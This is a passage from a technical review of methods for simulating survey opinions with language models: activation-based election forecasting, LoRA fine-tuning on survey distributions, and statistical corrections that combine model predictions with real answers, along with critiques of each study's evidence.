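Averaging these scores over all personas in an age group and over ten differently worded prompt templates gives one number per age group and party. Rescaling each party's numbers to sum to one then gives an estimate of how its supporters divide by age. The same procedure works for every other attribute.

### Where it beats the model's answers

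Ball and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with Qwen3-14B. The comparison data are national election surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom (2024), Germany and the Netherlands (2021), New Zealand (2020) and Canada (2019). For each attribute $k$, they compared the distances of two estimates from the survey:

$$\Delta_k=D_k^{\text{token probabilities}}-D_k^{\text{activations}} .$$

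Any positive $\Delta_k$, however small, counts as a win for mechanistic forecasting. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that are wins, and it varied widely.

| Attribute | Where it won more often | Where it won less often or results were mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Age, education, employment | United States, United Kingdom | New Zealand |
| Household income | Canada | United States |
| Political orientation | United Kingdom | Netherlands |
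| View on immigration | New Zealand | Germany |

In most countries, the method beat token probabilities more often in instruction-tuned models than in base models. This may only be because the token probabilities of instruction-tuned models are easier to beat, which may also explain the probes' larger improvement in Vicuna-7B.

The paper's figure of 24 million configurations counts combinations of personas, prompts, parties and models. There are far fewer comparisons with the surveys. The paper lists 25 parties and candidates for Qwen3-14B, so eight attributes yield about 200 comparisons per model, and many of those overlap. Adding personas makes each estimate steadier but doesn't add election results to test it against.

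### Is it an election forecast?

The win rates mostly concern how a party's supporters divide by age, education or opinion. An election forecast needs the share of people who vote for the party. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{party}\mid\text{age})=\frac{P(\text{age}\mid\text{party})\,P(\text{party})}{P(\text{age})} .$$

If 20% of a party's supporters are young, 40% are middle-aged and 40% are old, the party could have 5% of the vote or 50%. The missing factor, $P(\text{party})$, is the result a forecaster wants to know. Four of the six elections took place before any of the seven models existed, so "prediction" here often means recovering information that could have been in their training data.

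How a party's supporters divide among groups is still worth knowing, but an uninformative estimate can get it nearly right. Suppose the population is 30% young, 40% middle-aged and 30% old, and the party's supporters are 20/40/40. The model's token probabilities exaggerate the party's appeal to older people and imply 5/25/70, a Wasserstein distance of 0.45 from the truth. Now suppose the activation score is the same for every persona, and so carries no information about the party. Depending on how the sampling weights enter, the method then returns either an even spread over the age groups or the population's own 30/40/30. Both are 0.20 from the truth, so either would count as an improvement on the token probabilities.

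The reported win rates compare mechanistic forecasting only with token probabilities, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. The method did best on attributes where no single category dominates, as one would expect if flatness accounted for part of the gain. Comparing the method with the population's own distribution would show how much of the gain comes from flatness. That distribution is easy to get from a census for age and education, but not for political views.

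Ball and colleagues report errors in estimated vote shares within each category, such as the share of people in their thirties who vote for a party. They highlight the potential gains from using mechanistic forecasting whenever it is closer to the survey. This requires the survey results, as does keeping only the best-scoring prompt for each question, which Santurkar and colleagues did. Choosing the better of two estimates after seeing the survey results can never increase the error, and it lowers it even when the two methods are equally accurate. For two equally good estimates with independent, normally distributed errors, it reduces the average error by 41%.

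As a rule for choosing a method in advance, the team recommends mechanistic forecasting when the model's own output distribution for an attribute is fairly even, with a normalized entropy above 0.85. But the regression behind this rule used only cases where the method had done better ($\Delta_k>0$). It can show that gains are larger when entropy is high, but it would miss any similar increase in losses.

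The team tested the rule by replacing token probabilities with activation estimates on high-entropy attributes, and reports consistent improvements in median error. A harder test would set the threshold on five countries and apply it to the sixth. The reason for the gains is also unsettled, because the paper attributes them both to output probabilities that are too diffuse and to ones that are too concentrated.

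### Does the gain come from the party data?

The probes are trained on party positions that the model isn't given when it answers normally, so the extra data might explain the improvement. To test this, Ball and colleagues added the same kind of data to the persona prompt, with one example of a statement, response and comment for each party, and read the token probabilities again. The resulting predictions were much better than chance but worse than mechanistic forecasting for most parties.

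The control makes it unlikely that a brief reminder of what the parties stand for would be enough. A probe still gets more information than a prompted model, because it learns from all of a party's responses while each prompt contains only one. Small models may also use examples in a long prompt poorly.

In another control, probes trained on shuffled party labels performed near chance, so the probes trained on the correct labels had learned something about the parties. The team also gave the models 1,280 prompts that kept the persona but asked about something unrelated to politics, such as a favorite ice cream flavor. Amplifying the selected vectors made party names more likely, while amplifying randomly chosen vectors had no significant effect.

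However, a vector can make a party's name more likely without representing the party's politics. For Qwen3-14B, the paper lists the tokens closest to each party's value vectors. Some make political sense, such as "left" for Germany's Die Linke and "socialist" for New Zealand's Labour Party. Others seem to reflect spelling rather than politics. The list for the Conservative Party of Canada includes the word endings "ellation", "nect" and "apult", as in *constellation*, *connect* and *catapult*. The Liberal Party of Canada and Britain's Liberal Democrats have identical lists, with "raries", "rador" and "ngth", as in *libraries*, *Labrador* and *length*.

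Ball and colleagues take the less interpretable lists as a sign that the political signal is spread over many vectors. A simpler explanation is that some of these vectors promote words beginning with C or L. Such a vector would pass the reversal test and the ice cream test, because both measure only whether the party's name becomes more likely. Its activation could still vary usefully between personas, but it would then partly be an early version of the model's answer. That would be a weaker finding than separate knowledge of the party's supporters.

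### Survey data by other routes

Mechanistic forecasting needs no record of how anyone voted, but it uses survey data to build its personas. They match the election survey's proportions of respondents in each category, including ideology and views on immigration. A country without such a survey would have census figures for age and education but not for those opinions.

Other methods that avoid training on survey answers bring survey data in later. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) builds steering directions from 300 written dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The directions contain no information about any country. But to steer toward Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam, the team chose the strength that brought the model closest to that country's position in the World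 Values Survey. Steering along one value axis also shifted the model along another, much as the two axes are correlated among real people, so one strength setting can't match a country's position on both.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* uses no individual's survey answers, but it adjusts the simulated answers to match the survey's overall results and its breakdowns by party, which are what a pollster would be trying to find out. *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation* (2026) comes closer to doing without surveys when it derives a direction for each demographic group. It uses 40 questions for each trait and five persona instructions for each value of the trait, all written by GPT-4o. These directions could just as easily reflect a model's stereotypes of the group, and only a comparison with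 real answers would show whether they do.

Opinions can sometimes be read from a model's ordinary output. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) estimates Czech vote shares from models' answers to sociodemographic profiles, without probes or election statistics. The estimates recover the country's two main party blocs, and the arrangement of the parties agrees with experts' placements. The paper attributes this to the large amount of online writing about elections, which exposed the models to the link between demographics and votes. It also argues that errors about individuals do little harm if they are sufficiently uncorrelated across parties. Models that favor the majority answer for every profile don't meet that condition, and adding more profiles doesn't help.

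People write much less about small groups and local questions, which surveys also cover worst. Allmendinger, who helped develop mechanistic forecasting, said in a University of Bayreuth press release that real surveys remain indispensable for underrepresented groups (Hübner, 2026).

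## Does fine-tuning on surveys teach opinions or bring out stored ones?

Researchers can also *fine-tune* a language model, which means continuing its training on a narrower task, here predicting how groups answered survey questions. Fine-tuned models predict opinion distributions much better than the same models do when prompted without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may only teach the models to use information about the groups' opinions that they already stored, or it may mostly teach them how people tend to fill in surveys.

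### How the training works

Each training example pairs a prompt, which names a group and asks a survey question, with the group's real answers. Suh and colleagues minimize the average KL divergence between the real and predicted distributions:

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(g,q)\in T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{gq}\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid g,q)\big).$$

Here $T$ is the set of training examples, $\pi_{gq}$ is group $g$'s real opinion distribution on question $q$, $p_\phi$ is the distribution the model predicts over the answer options, and $\phi$ is the set of weights that training can change.

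LoRA keeps this cheap. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

In Llama-2-7B, $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With $r=8$, the setting Suh and colleagues used, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 weights. They added one such pair to each of two matrices in every layer's attention heads, for a total of about 4.2 million trainable weights, or 0.06% of the model. The same settings on Llama-3.1-8B give about 3.4 million, which is consistent with the nearly 300-fold reduction that Jahanparast and colleagues report for a probe.

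Fine-tuning works better when the model trains on the share of a group that chose each answer. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on only each group's most common answer, its average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.163, barely better than the 0.173 it got from prompting. Training on the shares lowered the distance to 0.106. Repeating each answer in proportion to its frequency worked almost as well (0.107) but needed 100 times as many examples.

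A model trained on individual respondents can get better at predicting their answers but worse at reproducing the group's distribution of answers. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, trained ordinary LoRA adapters on single answers to the World Values Survey. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then predicted 48.1% of answers correctly, up from 37.4% with a persona prompt, but the distance between its answer shares and the real ones rose from 0.266 to 0.288. This is probably because each simulated respondent gives one answer, so people with similar profiles all get the most probable one. The paper's method, PARADE, trains a separate small adapter for each trait value, such as "female" or a particular country, and adds them together. It reduced the distance to 0.172 and can represent combinations of traits absent from training.

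### What each explanation predicts

A *survey habit* is a regularity that holds whatever the topic, such as few people choosing the last option on a four-point scale. A model that learned only such habits would predict surveys better without knowing more about anyone's opinions. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | Fine-tuning connects stored knowledge to the answer | Fine-tuning teaches survey habits |
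|---|---|---|
| New questions | Predictions improve partly because groups differ correctly | Predictions improve equally whichever group the prompt names |
| New surveys | The gain persists | The gain shrinks where questions have another style |
| New groups | Predictions follow the group in the prompt | Predictions resemble those for the training groups |
| Opinions that change after pretraining | The gain disappears on questions where opinion moved | The gain is similar whether or not opinion moved |

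Both processes can happen in the same model, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

### New questions and new surveys

Suh and colleagues trained four base models on SubPOP's Pew questions and tested them on OpinionQA and on SubPOP's questions from the General Social Survey. They also screened for questions that appear in both Pew sets under slightly different wording. The table gives average Wasserstein distances:

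| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 40% on OpinionQA and by 34% to 42% on the other institution's survey. The models therefore did not learn patterns specific to Pew, but they could have learned patterns common to American polls, since Americans answered similar kinds of questions on similar scales in both surveys.

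The three smaller models achieved 72% to 78% of their total improvement with a random quarter of the SubPOP training data, or about 800 questions. After that, by the team's trend line for Mistral-7B, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 7%. Eight hundred questions are too few to teach a model Americans' views on everything in OpinionQA, so the early gain must come from something more general. That could be survey habits or better access to stored knowledge.

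Results across countries are less encouraging. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same loss on 150 questions from the World Values Survey in 46 countries, then tested seven models on other countries and on a separate block of questions. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the distance fell by 37% to 44% on familiar questions in new countries, but by only 10% to 16% on new questions.

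A model trained on a question can use other countries' answers to it, much as the group-blind baseline does. The small gain on new questions is therefore the better measure of how much fine-tuning helps with a new questionnaire. This gain is far smaller than the one Suh and colleagues found, perhaps because 150 questions are too few to learn from and the test questions cover different topics.

Cao and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. For the eight African countries left out of training, the instruction-tuned Llama's similarity score (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) fell from 0.881 to 0.820 on familiar questions and from 0.783 to 0.761 on new ones. Knowledge of a country's opinions should not depend on which letter labels an answer, so on familiar questions the model had apparently learned partly which letters were popular.

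The gain also depends on how badly a model does before fine-tuning. When only prompted, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.173 for the base version. Fine-tuning reduced these distances to 0.109 for the chat model and 0.106 for the base model. About two thirds of the chat model's improvement only brought it to where the base model had started. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat model remained clearly worse, at 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the fine-tuned base model.

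### New groups

SubPOP contains no age groups, so fine-tuning on it can't directly teach a model how the young differ from the old. Yet fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on it reduced the distance between the model's predictions and the answers of people aged 18 to 29 from 0.185 to 0.096. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning closed, on average, 44.7% of the gap between the prompted model and sampling noise for the four age groups, and 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data.

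Such averages could improve even if the model predicted the same answers for everyone. The team therefore compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. If the model uses the group named in the prompt, its predictions for college graduates should fit graduates best, people with some college less well, and people who had not finished high school worst. Across six levels of education, the fine-tuned model showed this pattern and the base model did not, although the fine-tuning data covered only college graduates and people who had not finished high school.

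A model could estimate the other levels from the two it has seen. But the team reports the same pattern for other traits, and when a trait is missing from the training data, the information about groups most likely comes from pretraining. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning connects stored knowledge to the answer, though the comparison shows the direction of the effect and doesn't show how much of the total gain comes from it.

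Cao and colleagues' control gives a rough answer for countries. They replaced the country in each test prompt with another chosen at random. This lowered the similarity score by an average of 0.026 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.005 before, so the fine-tuned models rely more on the country. If fine-tuning had taught only survey habits, the wrong country would not have lowered the score.

Even with the wrong country, though, the models kept between 47% (the base Llama) and 90% (a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model) of their improvement over ordinary prompting, so much of the gain did not depend on the country named. If anything, these figures underestimate that part of the gain, because naming the wrong country can make a model's predictions worse than naming none. The fine-tuned models' predictions still varied less between countries than real answers do.

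### Opinions that change later

Surveys are most useful when opinion is changing, but there is little evidence that fine-tuned models can predict such changes. Suh and colleagues did not test their models on questions from a later period than the training data, and they name changing opinions as an open problem. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that models' answers match the opinions of contemporary populations more closely than those of earlier ones. The opinions stored in a model seem to belong to a particular time, and fine-tuning on old surveys cannot teach it what happened afterward.

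Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried SubPOP fine-tuning on later Pew waves. They asked models to simulate individual panelists and compared the average answers with the real ones. On a question about living standards, the average was off by 45% after fine-tuning and by 48% with a demographic prompt. On a question about whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions, it was off by 33% after fine-tuning and by 31% with the prompt. The real average on the Supreme Court question was 3.57 on a scale where 4 means "poor", so an error that large can only mean that the simulated panelists rated the justices much too favorably.

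Fine-tuning brought no clear benefit in this test, but the passage of time is only one possible reason. The test had only two questions, and its prompts described individuals by 25 traits, whereas SubPOP trains a model on groups defined by a single trait. A proper test would use questions asked after pretraining ended and compare results where opinion had changed with results where it had not.

### Does fine-tuning re-teach what the model encodes?

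Robbani suggests that fine-tuning may re-teach a model what it already encodes about groups, and that this might explain why fine-tuning transfers poorly to other surveys. Robbani did not test this idea. The poor transfer is also doubtful, since the gain was as large on the General Social Survey as on OpinionQA.

The probing results make the first half of the hypothesis plausible. According to a secondary summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues, a probe achieves at least 85% of the gain from LoRA, so changing the model's layers adds little. But both methods train on the same survey answers and can pick up the same patterns, so we can't tell from their similar gains what either one learned.

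Robbani's probes recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions, while Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned model adjusted to the group in the prompt. Either fine-tuning builds something that those probes could not find in the original model, or the probes were applied to the wrong part of the model. To test this, one could fit the same probe to a model before and after fine-tuning and compare how well it orders the groups on new questions. If the probe could already recover the order before fine-tuning, then fine-tuning would mostly be teaching the model to use that order in its answers.

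### Do the answers fit together?

Suppose half of a population supports one policy and half supports another. These halves may be the same people, or they may have no one in common. A model can get both shares right and still be wrong about this overlap, which social scientists often want to study.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. The study computed ten groups' average answers to each question, then measured which averages rise and fall together across the groups. The fine-tuned model came closer than persona prompting to the real share of people giving each answer. Persona prompting was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, but neither method came close to the human pattern.

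The result is weak evidence about SubPOP-style training, because OpinionGPT was fine-tuned on Reddit posts, not survey answers. The correlations are also across groups rather than individuals. Four of the ten groups are defined by geography, so two questions can correlate strongly just because Latin Americans and Germans differ on both.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran a closer test with individuals. They trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of only 74 people from a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19. They then used the model to predict how well each of the other respondents could tell true claims from false ones, and how that ability correlates with 12 traits such as education and skepticism.

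| Method | Agreement with the real correlations (1 is perfect) | Distance from the real distribution | Correlation with each person's real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one question at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| The same, with five pilot respondents as examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| LoRA, answering in words | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| LoRA, answering through a new output network | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

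The two LoRA versions were trained on the same people and differ only in their last step. The better one replaces the usual choice of a token with a small new network that takes the final activations as input. Its advantage agrees with the finding that the unembedding is a poor way to get survey answers from a model. Testing whether LoRA contributed anything would also require training the new network on an otherwise unchanged model, as a nonlinear probe. The study drew only one pilot sample. The best prompt, which used no pilot answers, came close to the best fine-tuned model on the correlations.

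### What can a few hundred real answers buy?

A survey of 300 people has a margin of error of about 5.7 percentage points for a 50/50 split, before weighting. If the researcher wants the whole population's answer to that one question, a language model can add little. The safest way to use one is to let the real answers correct it, as Krsteski and colleagues did:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\lambda\,\hat y_j\big).$$

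The first term averages the model's predictions $\hat y_i$ for a large number $N$ of people whose traits are known. The second term uses the $n$ people who answered to remove the model's average error. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model, and at $\lambda=0$ the estimate is the average of the real answers.

With 100 real answers, the best $\lambda$ averaged 0.30 for the question on living standards and 0.05 for the one on the Supreme Court, so the model's predictions had little weight in the estimate. They improved precision as much as adding 1% to 14% more respondents would. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the maximum gain is $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real answers across individuals. A correlation of 0.3 is equivalent to at most 10% more respondents, and doubling the effective sample would require a correlation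 of 0.71.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers from a diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

Small subgroups offer more room for improvement. Among those 300 people there may be only 15 rural women, whose answers alone are nearly useless. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, reason that a model may be unable to predict how many people like sports cars but may still predict correctly that young people like them more than middle-aged people do. They first fine-tune the model on the small sample in the usual way. Then they use many pairs of subgroups to estimate how changing one trait, such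 as urban to rural, shifts the model's predictions. Applying this shift to urban women gives a steadier target for rural women, and a second round of training moves the model toward it.

The method assumes that a given change shifts everyone's answers in the same way. If living in the country moved men's and women's opinions in opposite directions, the method would tend to erase a real difference.

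Huang and colleagues also tested the small sample's own shares as the prediction, a comparison that most studies leave out. Across 100 questions from five surveys, these shares had an average distance of 0.135 from the full results. The usual fine-tuning hardly improved on this, with distances of 0.121 and 0.119 for two Qwen3 models and 0.139 for Llama-3-8B. The new method's distances were between 0.103 and 0.113.

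The paper reports a saving of 53% to 69% in real data. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the average improvements of 16% to 24% would correspond to a saving of only 30% to 42%. The larger figures presumably come from more favorable cases. The baselines also don't include an ordinary regression that pools the same answers across traits, which might achieve some of this gain without a language model.

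For questions that nobody has asked yet, the researcher's 300 answers matter less than public archives such as SubPOP. The methods differ mainly in what they need:

| Method | Real data needed | Access and computing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for percentages | None | Any model, a few replies per prediction | Usually better than letter probabilities |
| Correcting the percentages | 1 to 10 opinion distributions | Any model, almost no computing | Large for poor percentages, little or none for good ones |
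| Probe | Hundreds of questions with many groups' answers | Open weights, one run per prompt | At least 85% of LoRA's gain |
| Fine-tuning | About 800 questions for most of the gain, more for the rest | Open weights, data-center GPUs | 32% to 42% less error than the best prompt |

Kambhatla and colleagues tested a simple correction for which 300 people answering ten questions each supply enough distributions. On OpinionQA, it raised the alignment score of a small OLMo model's percentages from 68.5 to 81.5 but slightly lowered Claude 3.5's, from 91.9 to 91.6. It also made predictions worse for some groups, so it needs to be checked for each group.

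Claude's uncorrected score corresponds to a normalized Wasserstein distance of about 0.08, while Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored between 0.094 and 0.106. The two studies used different selections of OpinionQA questions and may scale the distance differently, so this doesn't prove that a good assistant beats a fine-tuned base model. But it does mean researchers should try asking a strong current model for percentages before training anything, and set aside some real answers to check the result.
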